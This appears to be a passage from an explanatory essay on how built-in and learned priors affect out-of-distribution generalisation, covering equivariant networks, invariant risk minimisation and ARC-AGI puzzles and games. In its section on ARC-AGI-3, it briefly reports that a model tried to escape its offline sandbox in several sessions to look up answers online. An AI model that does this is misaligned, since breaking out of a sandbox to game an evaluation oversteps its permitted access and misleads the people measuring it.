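Marcus's copying network would have handled odd numbers if all the digits had shared one set of weights. Sharing weights builds a prior into the architecture. Designers can also build a prior into the training objective, by penalising rules they expect to fail outside the training distribution, or let a network learn one from other tasks first.

### Convolution and equivariance

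A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Take a row of eight pixels with one bright spot:

0 0 0 5 0 0 0 0

Suppose the filter doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours, and a ReLU then turns negative results into zero. The output is

0 0 0 10 0 0 0 0.

If the spot moves one place to the right, so does the 10. This property is called *equivariance*. For a layer f and a transformation g, such as a shift, *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) writes it as

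f(g(x)) = g(f(x)).

A classifier needs *invariance*, meaning its answer stays the same when g transforms the input: f(g(x)) = f(x). Summing the layer's outputs achieves this here, because the total is 10 wherever the spot is.

Convolution is a strong prior because it applies the same small filter at every position in an image. A three-by-three filter has nine weights, whereas a layer with a separate weight from every pixel to every output would need about 2.5 billion for a 224-by-224 greyscale image and an output of the same size.

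Real convolutional networks are less consistent, because most of them save computation by discarding some outputs. Suppose a layer keeps only the even positions. The total is still 10 when the spot is in the fourth place, but 0 when the spot is in the fifth. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traces much of the problem to this step. One network they studied keeps only one position in 60 in each direction, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600.

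Researchers moved pictures by a single pixel and checked whether the network's answer changed. Across three standard architectures, it changed in 5 to 14% of cases with ordinary crops, and in 11 to 29% when they shrank the picture and placed it on a black background. The networks had trained on randomly shifted crops, which should have taught them to ignore position, but they had learned to do so only for pictures that closely resembled the training pictures.

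One remedy is to blur the outputs before discarding any. Suppose each output becomes half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour, and only the even places are kept. A spot of 10 in the fourth place becomes 2.5, 5 and 2.5 in places three to five, so the kept outputs add up to 5. A spot of 10 in the fifth place gives 2.5 in both the fourth and sixth places, which also adds up to 5. Blurring helps less in a deep network because each layer of ReLUs adds new sharp detail. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, instead let the network choose which set of positions to keep based on the signals. Its answers then stayed the same under every shift, with no loss of accuracy.

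That guarantee assumes that pixels leaving the picture on one side come back on the other. When a camera turns slightly, new pixels enter instead. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested realistic shifts of one pixel. ResNet-50 changed its label in 5.5% of cases, and a version of CLIP trained on two billion pictures did so in 5.6%. A convolutional network designed to handle shifts did so in about 1%. Training on thousands of times more data did not make CLIP as stable as the network designed for shifts, although DINOv2, another model trained on a very large collection, changed its label in 2.4% of cases.

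### Vision transformers

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) tried a much weaker prior. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them like the words of a sentence. The network starts with no information about which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn the layout of a picture from examples.

Vision transformers pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures were less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. The best transformer pre-trained on 303 million pictures scored 88.6% on ImageNet and needed about a quarter of the computation used by a large convolutional network, which scored 87.5% after pre-training on the same collection. Of two smaller networks, the convolutional one did much better than the transformer with 9 million pictures but worse with 90 million. The transformers had also learned similar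 position labels for neighbouring patches, so they had learned some of the structure that convolution builds in.

However, the convolutional networks in this comparison were an older type. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained a newer convolutional design on about four billion labelled pictures. It reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, roughly the same as vision transformers with similar computing budgets. With that much data, the convolutional prior seems to have made little difference. But both studies trained the networks further on ImageNet before testing them, so these scores don't show which design copes better with a distribution shift.

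A transformer can also have exact symmetry built in. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned one so that shifting a picture would hardly change the model's internal description of it. When pictures were shifted at random, with pixels that left one side re-entering on the other, the original model kept its label 91.4% of the time and the new version 99.5%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 82.0% to 81.8%, and the new version needed more computation.

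### Does built-in symmetry still pay at scale?

Rotating a molecule does not change its chemistry, so if the input to a network that predicts atom positions is rotated, the predicted structure should rotate with it. Google DeepMind built this symmetry into AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. It does not have the symmetry built in, and learned to handle different orientations by training on randomly rotated copies.

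Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, give practical reasons for dropping the symmetry. Removing most of the old module's complexity had made AlphaFold 2 only slightly less accurate, and its way of describing proteins was awkward for other kinds of molecule. AlphaFold 3 is more accurate, but too much else changed to tell whether dropping the symmetry helped.

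*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) made a controlled comparison between an ordinary transformer and one equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts. Both were trained to predict how solid objects move and collide in simulated scenes. With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better. The ordinary one caught up when it trained for thousands of passes with *data augmentation*, which randomly transforms copies of the scenes.

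With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformers still had about half the error at every computing budget. If C is the number of calculations used in training, the best achievable errors were roughly

ordinary: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant: 0.14 / C^0.236.

At 10^18 calculations, the ordinary transformer would need about twelve times as much computation to match the equivariant one. Their performance curves would meet near 10^27 calculations, about a hundred times what the largest language models of 2024 used, but the margins of error are too wide to say whether they would meet at all. Counting calculations also makes the equivariant design look more efficient than it was in practice, because it ran less efficiently on existing chips, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time.

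Later studies, by contrast, found advantages to building in symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. Ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 28% for a network without built-in symmetry and by about 60% for the one with the most detailed symmetry, so the advantage of built-in symmetry grew with scale. Penalising the first network for breaking the symmetry did not make it improve any faster. The architectures differed in other ways, which may explain part of the gap. *Zatom-1* (2026) also reports that an equivariant version of its model for molecules learned faster and scored higher.

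By contrast, Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues trained a transformer without built-in rotational symmetry to predict several properties of molecules (*Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, 2026). It matched or beat the existing reference models and needed less compute to run, and larger versions violated the symmetry less.

A correct symmetry can do harm when designers simplify its implementation to save computation. Equivariant networks describe an atom's surroundings with a series of angular patterns, from coarse to fine. Fine patterns take so much computation that designers usually leave them out. In a gold crystal, each atom's neighbours are arranged so regularly that the coarse patterns almost cancel out. In experiments, networks limited to coarse patterns could fit a training structure, but for quantities that depended on finer patterns, they often did no better on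 new structures than predicting zero. Networks with the complete series did generalise.

A transformer has a prior about symmetry even when nobody has deliberately given it one. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that transformers learn rotations easily because of how they calculate one point's influence on another. In the simplest case, a transformer multiplies the two points' matching coordinates and adds up the results. For the points (1, 0) and (1, 1), this gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and the result is still 1. Small transformers trained on rotated, shifted or resized shapes also learned to ignore larger changes of the same kind than they had seen in training. They had much more trouble with transformations that alter angles, such as stretching.

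Learned symmetry can still be less reliable after a distribution shift. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that how well networks learned a symmetry often depended more on the amount of data and the training method than on the architecture, but every kind of network followed the symmetry less closely on out-of-distribution data. In *Amortised adaptive importance sampling* (2026), a system that learns to draw samples from probability distributions did better on modified distributions, and somewhat worse on the kind it had trained on, when it had built-in symmetry to changes of scale. Without that symmetry, the system had probably learned the usual scale, which helped only as long as the scale stayed the same.

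### Right answers from the wrong parts

A prior can also produce perfect scores on new cases for a narrow reason. In *Out-of-distribution generalisation is hard*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) built two sets of tasks in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles on coloured grids. In one set, a network had to move an object, and in the other it had to rotate one. Each set had two shapes, two colours and two actions, making eight combinations. The networks trained on four. Of the other four, three differed from the nearest training combination in one respect and the last in two.

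One network copies pixels from the input to the output, with a bias towards copying whole rows and columns. On the moving tasks, it got every new combination right, while a standard transformer scored about 40% when one attribute differed and 0% when two did. But on the rotation tasks, the biased network also failed completely on the most distant combination.

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis traced which pixels went where and found that the network shuffled rows and columns of the grid instead of picking out the object and applying an action to it. Shuffling is enough for moving things but makes rotation difficult. They conclude that a high score on new combinations is not enough to show that a network has learned reusable parts. Copying rows is a good rule for the moving tasks, but the score misleads people who take it as evidence of a more general ability, much as the CoinRun agents' scores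 suggested that they had learned to look for the coin.

### Asking for features that stay reliable

A prior can also be built into the training objective. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) proposed an objective that should avoid spurious features without anyone having to name them. It needs training data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals. A spurious feature will often predict the answer better in some environments than others, while the intended feature should be equally reliable in all of them.

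The method divides a network into a part Φ, which extracts features, and a last layer w, which turns them into an answer. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w, Φ) over all environments,

on condition that w is the best last layer for Φ in each environment separately.

Their main test used handwritten digits coloured red or green, which the network had to sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The researchers changed a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. Colour predicted it 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A network that uses colour should be 80% confident in the first environment and 90% confident in the second, and no single last layer can give both confidence levels. Using shape meets the condition because the network should be 75%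 confident in both environments.

Checking the condition exactly takes too much computation, so the method adds a penalty instead. For each environment, it measures how steeply the loss changes as the network's output is scaled slightly up or down, squares this slope and multiplies it by a constant λ. Suppose a network uses colour and settles on 85% confidence. Its losses in the two environments add up to 0.85, and the slopes are 0.087 and −0.087. With λ at 100, the penalty is 1.5 and the total is 2.35. A network that uses shape has a higher loss, 1.12, but no penalty, so its total is lower.

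In the test environment, colour matched the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training scored about 17%, and the new method about 67%, not far below the best possible 75%.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a simple mathematical model and found that invariant risk minimization can fail unless there are more training environments than spurious features. A hospital scan may contain hundreds of incidental features, but few studies have data from hundreds of hospitals.

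*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared many such methods, using the same architecture and the same amount of tuning for each. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven collections of pictures from different sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Within a collection, a network trains on all but one source and is tested on the one left out. No method beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point in accuracy on average.

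Much of the earlier advantage seems to have come from weak baselines and tuning. In a real application, practitioners have to choose λ without labelled examples from the new environment. On coloured digits, invariant risk minimisation lost most of its advantage when researchers chose its settings using only the training environments.

The result has largely held up, and it agrees with the tumour test in WILDS. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) did get an improvement with a much simpler technique, which averages a network's weights over many training steps and makes no use of the environments. It beat the best previous results on five of DomainBed's collections by 1.6 points on average. Group-robust training improved results on Waterbirds much more, but the researchers had labelled the spurious feature there. An objective seems to help most when it adds information about what will change.

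### Priors from earlier learning

Instead of writing a prior into the architecture or the objective, one can train a network on many small problems that have the desired structure. Suppose half of all coins are fair and the other half always land heads. After three heads in a row, the chance that a coin is of the second kind is 8/9, and the chance of another head is

8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 94.4%.

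A statistician would get this from Bayes' rule, which combines a prior with evidence. But a network can learn to give the same answer without anyone programming the rule. If it trains on the tosses of millions of such simulated coins, it minimises its loss by predicting a 94.4% chance of heads after three heads, because that is how often a fourth head follows.

McCoy and Griffiths (2025) applied this idea to language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They drew many artificial languages from a Bayesian prior that gives higher probability to languages with simple descriptions. For each language, they briefly trained a copy of a neural network on a few sentences and tested it on new ones. They adjusted the original network's starting weights so that future copies would do better after the same brief training. By the end, these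 weights contained an approximation of the prior.

The resulting network learned new artificial languages from a handful of examples about as well as the Bayesian learner, and far faster. It could also train on ordinary English text, which would have been impractical for the Bayesian learner, and did slightly better on that text than the same network with ordinary starting weights. Lake and Baroni's training on miniature languages worked similarly, but McCoy and Griffiths could state in advance which prior they wanted the network to have.

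TabPFN applies the same idea to tables of data, such as patients' measurements. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on a huge number of artificial tables generated from random networks of cause and effect. Given a real table with some answers missing, the transformer fills them in without further training. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours.

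Designers can include distribution shift in such a prior. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues trained *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) on artificial tables whose causal relationships changed gradually over time. On 18 datasets with shifts of this kind, the model's accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest alternative. It had learned how relationships tend to change, which it could not have learned from any amount of data from a single unchanging process.

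A learned prior can be wrong too. The network trained on fair and two-headed coins will predict a 50% chance of heads on every flip after the first tail, even if the coin lands heads 70% of the time.

### Does ordinary pre-training supply good priors?

Some critics of deep learning say that networks extrapolate badly because they have bad priors. The universal approximation theorem, which is sometimes cited in reply, does not answer this criticism. It shows that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, but only over a limited range of inputs. Those functions include wrong continuations of the training data as well as right ones, so the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find a right one.

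A better reply is that networks acquire good priors through pre-training. A model that has seen a large part of the web has learned which patterns are common, and it can apply that knowledge to a new task with few examples. Gemini's success at reversing facts in its prompt fits this account, as does CLIP's accuracy on sketches. People who take this view tend to think built-in priors matter little, and cite the vision transformer as evidence.

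However, a prior learned from the web favours whatever is common there. GPT-4, for example, has trouble with rare ciphers. Pre-training therefore helps most when the new task is similar in structure to something in the pre-training data, even if the details are new.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against building in knowledge in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had always proved most effective in the end. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to program in human knowledge of the subject. This helped for a while, but then progress slowed, and methods based on large-scale search and learning overtook these systems. Sutton wanted researchers to build systems that can make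 discoveries, instead of building in what people have already discovered.

The vision transformer fits this pattern, and Smith and colleagues say their result reinforces the lesson, since data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay within days, arguing in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people were still building in knowledge. Human designers chose convolution because they knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Sutton allows for this, noting that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances but discard the older hand-made features.

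Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also dispute the lesson's assumption that more computation will eventually cancel out the head start from a built-in prior. In their experiments, the networks with more symmetry improved faster as computation grew, so more computation would have widened their lead. If Abbott and colleagues' results hold more generally, though, the outcome depends on the task and on how efficiently each design runs.

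The lesson also concerns what happens as computation grows, but data do not always grow with it. A hospital studying a rare disease may never have more than a few hundred cases, however cheap chips become.

### True and false assumptions

Built-in priors are most useful when data are scarce and the assumption is exactly true. If turning a picture by 90 degrees never changes the right answer, each labelled picture gives the answer for all four orientations. Data augmentation can supply the same information, but the network needs training time to learn the symmetry and learns it only approximately. In the earlier example of objects with ten attributes, knowing that one attribute is irrelevant reduces the number of cases to cover from ten billion to one billion.

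If an assumption built into a model is false, more data cannot correct the errors it causes. For example, a classifier that is completely insensitive to rotation cannot tell a 6 from a 9. If all ten digits are equally common, it can classify at most 90% of them correctly, no matter how many examples it is trained on. Similarly, a network that treats mirror images alike cannot detect that a patient's heart is on the wrong side.

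A symmetry sometimes holds only if the inputs are chosen carefully. Falling objects do not behave the same way in every orientation, because gravity pulls them down. Brehmer and colleagues made the symmetry exact by giving the network the direction of gravity as an input and rotating that direction along with the scene. For most everyday categories, nobody knows of a comparable rule. A picture of a chair still shows a chair after it is shifted or resized, but no known symmetry relates an armchair to a bar stool.

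Designers can also build in only part of what they know. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured where transformers for physics failed to learn a symmetry and added only the structure needed to correct those failures. This made the models more stable and more accurate while still letting them learn the rest from data.

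## Solving unfamiliar tasks at run time

A system can also work out the rules of a new task after training, while doing the task. Researchers call this *test-time adaptation*. If it works well enough, neither the training data nor the designer has to supply the right rules in advance.

The best-known tests of this ability come from the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined general intelligence in terms of efficiency. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, summarise it as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently and to solve novel problems that a system was neither designed nor trained for. On this definition, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with training data, as KataGo's developers did with self-play. Eventually solving a problem is also weak evidence, because blind trial and error could solve any task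 given unlimited resources, as Case and Danger point out in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*.

### A new rule in every puzzle

Chollet's first test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of grid puzzles, which Dimitriadis and Samothrakis imitated. Each puzzle shows usually about three solved examples in which a hidden rule turns an input grid into an output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input, and gets two attempts.

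In a simple puzzle of this kind, each input might contain several grey shapes on a black background. Each output is the same grid, except that the shape with the most cells is red. The solver then gets a grid with different shapes and has to colour the largest one red. This requires only knowledge of objects and counting, which children acquire before about the age of four. But no two puzzles share a rule, so a solver can't learn the rule for one by practising another.

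ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder puzzles, which usually combine two or more rules. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle without training.

In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet said that language models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering and had been trained on the public puzzles, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

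### Did the models already know the puzzles?

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues argued that such models reason well only where their training data cover the subject. They said AI could reliably automate a task if the pre-training data contained enough knowledge of the field and the task gave feedback that a program could check. They did not think human reasoning depends on knowledge in the same way.

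Part of their evidence came from their tests of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had almost certainly seen a lot of ARC material in training.

Training can prepare a model in this way even when the test puzzles are kept secret. If the secret puzzles come from the same process as the public ones, they are in-distribution for a model trained on the public ones. Chollet and colleagues call this a new form of overfitting. They could not tell how much it raised scores, or whether developers had done it on purpose. The colour names show only that Gemini knew the format, not that it knew the rule of any particular secret puzzle. Chollet and colleagues also accepted that reasoning models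 could adapt to tasks somewhat different from what the models knew.

At the time, the best entry in the annual ARC Prize contest had solved 24.03% of the secret ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Under the ARC Prize foundation's rules (2026), entries run without internet access, so they cannot use GPT or Claude. Commercial models scored much higher. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2.

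Chollet and colleagues thought that closing the remaining gap in accuracy would take engineering more than new science, and the gap closed within a year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's entry scored 91.25% in the 2026 contest and that four teams passed 85%. The entrants could learn from the public puzzles and generate more like them, so these scores are weak evidence against the argument about coverage, and a new format tests it better.

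### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games. At each step, a system receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of the actions it may take (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). Nobody tells it which cells form an object, what the actions do or how to win.

A simplified game in this style might show a blue square in a maze, a white L in one corner of the screen, a yellow tile, and a door marked with an L lying on its side. The player tries the four buttons and finds that they move the square. Moving the square onto the yellow tile gives the white L a quarter turn. The door opens when the two Ls match, and then the next level begins, perhaps with a new kind of tile.

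The score, called *relative human action efficiency*, compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing the game for the first time. If the baseline for a level is 40 actions, a system gets full marks for finishing in 40 or fewer and loses marks for taking 120. A score of 100% requires finishing every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. This is a high standard even for people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

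The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. Scores then rose quickly, but they depended heavily on the *harness*, the software around a model that stores its notes, runs its code and passes it observations. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness, the *provider adapter*, also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the first results for both.

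| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – | Faisal |

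GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

### Writing the game down as a program

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves. Other systems write the rules as code. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a Python program meant to behave exactly like the game.

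In the maze game, the program would convert the picture into a few variables, such as the position of the square and the direction of the white L. It would then need rules for how buttons and tiles change these variables. For example, "Right" adds one to the horizontal position unless there is a wall, and the yellow tile turns the L. The agent tests the rules by checking whether the program correctly predicts the result of every action taken so far. If any prediction is wrong, the agent rewrites the program.

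A program that listed every past observation would also pass this test, but it would not predict new ones. Rodionov's agent therefore keeps simplifying its program, deliberately applying the bias towards simplicity that ordinary networks have by default.

The last step is to plan inside the program. Suppose the maze has 200 open squares and the L can point in four directions. The game then has 800 possible states, and with four buttons there are 3,200 possible moves. After the agent has tried perhaps thirty moves, a few lines of code can predict the results of all 3,200. A computer can then search the 800 states in a fraction of a second for the shortest way through the door. The search uses no actions in the real game, so writing a program helps a lot when the score counts actions.

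As with the objects that had ten attributes, a few examples are enough given the right assumption, but here the agent finds that assumption during the game. If the agent is wrong about a tile it has never stepped on, its prediction will fail when it steps there, and every later version of the program must also fit what happened.

Zeng and colleagues' harness, Schema, makes models follow a procedure of this kind. It separates deciding which objects and properties matter from finding out how actions change them. On the 25 public games, it scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result.

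Newer models write such programs without being told to. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes an experiment by the developer Jeremy Berman. He gave Claude Opus 5 a computer without internet access, a command for making moves and a log of the game so far. His prompt did not ask for programs, and nothing in the set-up was specific to ARC. Over the 25 public games, the model wrote 269 programs with nearly 12,700 lines of code. It wrote code to read the screen in every game, search functions in 23 and a working simulator in nine. It scored 96.2%, compared with 30.2% in the official test, and the run cost $540.

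### How much the harness contributes

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's researchers because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the official harness at the time deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind the moves, so it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

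The researchers changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores exclude provider-specific settings so that it can compare models fairly.

Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different questions. A standard harness is useful for ranking models under equal conditions. Deleting a model's reasoning is a strange handicap in a test of whether it can learn an unfamiliar game, since human players remember what they were thinking. The two settings add no knowledge of the games.

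GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that losing its earlier reasoning mainly made the model repeat work. With the standard harness, which does not preserve that reasoning, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium to maximum.

Memory alone does not explain the rise since March. GPT-5.6 Sol had both of OpenAI's settings but scored only 38.3%, on public games that seem easier for it than the hidden ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with similar help. When Berman ran GPT-5.6 Sol in the set-up he had used for Opus 5, it scored 73.7% and needed about three times as many actions. Scores with the standard harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months.

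It is less clear which parts of the more elaborate harnesses are necessary. Rodionov (2026) notes in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* that his first agent combined modelling, simplifying and checking, so he could not tell from its score which of them mattered. Strands Agents, a software project, describes research in which an agent kept its history in a log and looked up only the relevant parts. The agent scored about as well as Schema and a similar harness while using roughly a fifth as much text. A capable model may need little more than a good memory and the means to run code.

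### Small systems that learn from one puzzle

Unlike a harness, *test-time training* changes the model's parameters, by running a short extra round of gradient descent on the current puzzle's solved examples. Three examples are very few, so developers make more by altering them. Rotating and mirroring the grids gives eight versions of each, or 24 in total, and swapping the colours gives many more. Chollet and colleagues credit test-time training with the top contest scores of both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 winner, NVARC, also relied heavily on synthetic puzzles.

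CompressARC shows how far a system can get with no training data at all. It is a network with only 76,000 parameters, which start at random and train for about 20 minutes on a single puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Its objective is to find the shortest description of the puzzle:

total length = length of the rule + length of the corrections it needs.

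If a puzzle has three outputs of 100 cells each and ten possible colours, listing all 300 cells takes about 1,000 bits. A 60-bit rule that gets two cells wrong needs two corrections. Each correction specifies one of 300 cells and one of ten colours, which takes about 11.6 bits, so the total is about 83 bits. A 75-bit rule that makes no mistakes is shorter overall, so it is the better guess.

Case and Danger's AlexNot applies the same principle without a neural network. It tries out small programs, keeps and varies those that compress the examples best, and uses hand-written detectors for basic concepts to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. Combined with NVARC, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC's winning score the year before was 24.03%, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. The two seem to solve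 partly different puzzles, which gives some support to Marcus's case for combining neural networks with symbolic rules.

In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the public training puzzles and on the test puzzles with their answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card, and the model solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. He notes that every concept in the test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. A solver therefore has to recombine familiar concepts rather than discover new ones.

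These systems suggest that solving unfamiliar puzzles doesn't always require broad training data. Both needed priors from their designers, who built symmetries into CompressARC's architecture and detectors into AlexNot. Both also perform far worse than systems trained on more data, especially on puzzles that combine several rules.

### Built on the spot or covered in training?

The leading models may have adapted to the games, or their training may have covered similar ones. Developers had 25 public games from March onwards and could have generated thousands more in the same style. Keeping the other games hidden prevents models from memorising solutions, but it does not prevent practice on the same kind of task, as Chollet and colleagues argued about the grid puzzles. Results on the public games are even weaker evidence of adaptation. In Berman's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to escape its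 offline environment in seven of 25 sessions to look for answers on the internet, though Opus 5 never did.

Practice on similar games could teach a model to expect walls, keys and doors, and to write a simulator when it meets something new. The model would still have to work out during play what the yellow tile does in a game it has never seen. The simulator directly records what the model has worked out, and anyone can read it to check whether it contains the game's actual rules. A score alone does not provide this check. The network that solved ARC-like moving tasks by copying rows and columns looked perfect until researchers traced its pixels.

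The two explanations are therefore compatible. Pre-training supplies a broad prior, including knowledge of code and of how games tend to work, and the model uses it to build a narrow rule at run time. This still counts as coverage only if "covered" includes any small world that a short program can describe. That limit is much weaker than the one Chollet and colleagues seemed to have in mind in January.

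Success on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that an image classifier will cope with scans from a new hospital. The benchmark's games show everything relevant on the screen, and a wrong rule soon produces a visibly wrong prediction. A scan from an unfamiliar machine offers neither advantage. Nobody can write a short program for what a tumour looks like, and the scan does not reveal whether the diagnosis was right.

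The score is also an incomplete measure of efficiency. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. GPT-6 Astra meets that standard of efficiency for actions on these games. But the score excludes computation, which cost between $17,000 and $19,000 per run with the provider adapter, and everything the model learned before its first move.

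### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics provided a second test in 2026, since no training set can contain the solution to a problem that has been open for decades. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which concerns networks of points and lines that stay in one piece when any single line is removed. The conjecture is that every such network has a set of loops in which each line lies on exactly two loops, as each edge of a cube lies on exactly two faces. According to Faisal, OpenAI also produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids under an outside force, and Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

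These results are strong evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have seen. They fit the account of the games well, because a proof, like a simulator, is built from known parts and lets a model find errors along the way. A model can try thousands of approaches and discard those that fail. Parts of the method may not have been new, however, since the training data contain a huge amount of mathematics.

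Success in one of these areas does not guarantee success in the other. The model that proved the cycle double cover conjecture scored 7.8% on the games, and even with its reasoning preserved it did worse than OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

ARC Prize's organisers accept that the proofs and the games both draw on the ability to set goals, plan, remember and explore. In Faisal's account, they reply that AI has shown it can work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them, but that creating new ideas is a separate ability. They call the difference the "invention gap" and plan to test it with ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

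The distinction is easiest to defend for the choice of problem. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, so Alpöge and Claude did not have to discover that the question was worth asking. The solution is a harder case, because a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years presumably needed an idea that none of them had tried. Anyone designing a test of invention will have to specify how new an idea must be to count, and most people might not pass the test either.

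## What human learning owes to experience

People are the usual evidence that a learner can generalise better than current networks do. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*).

Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

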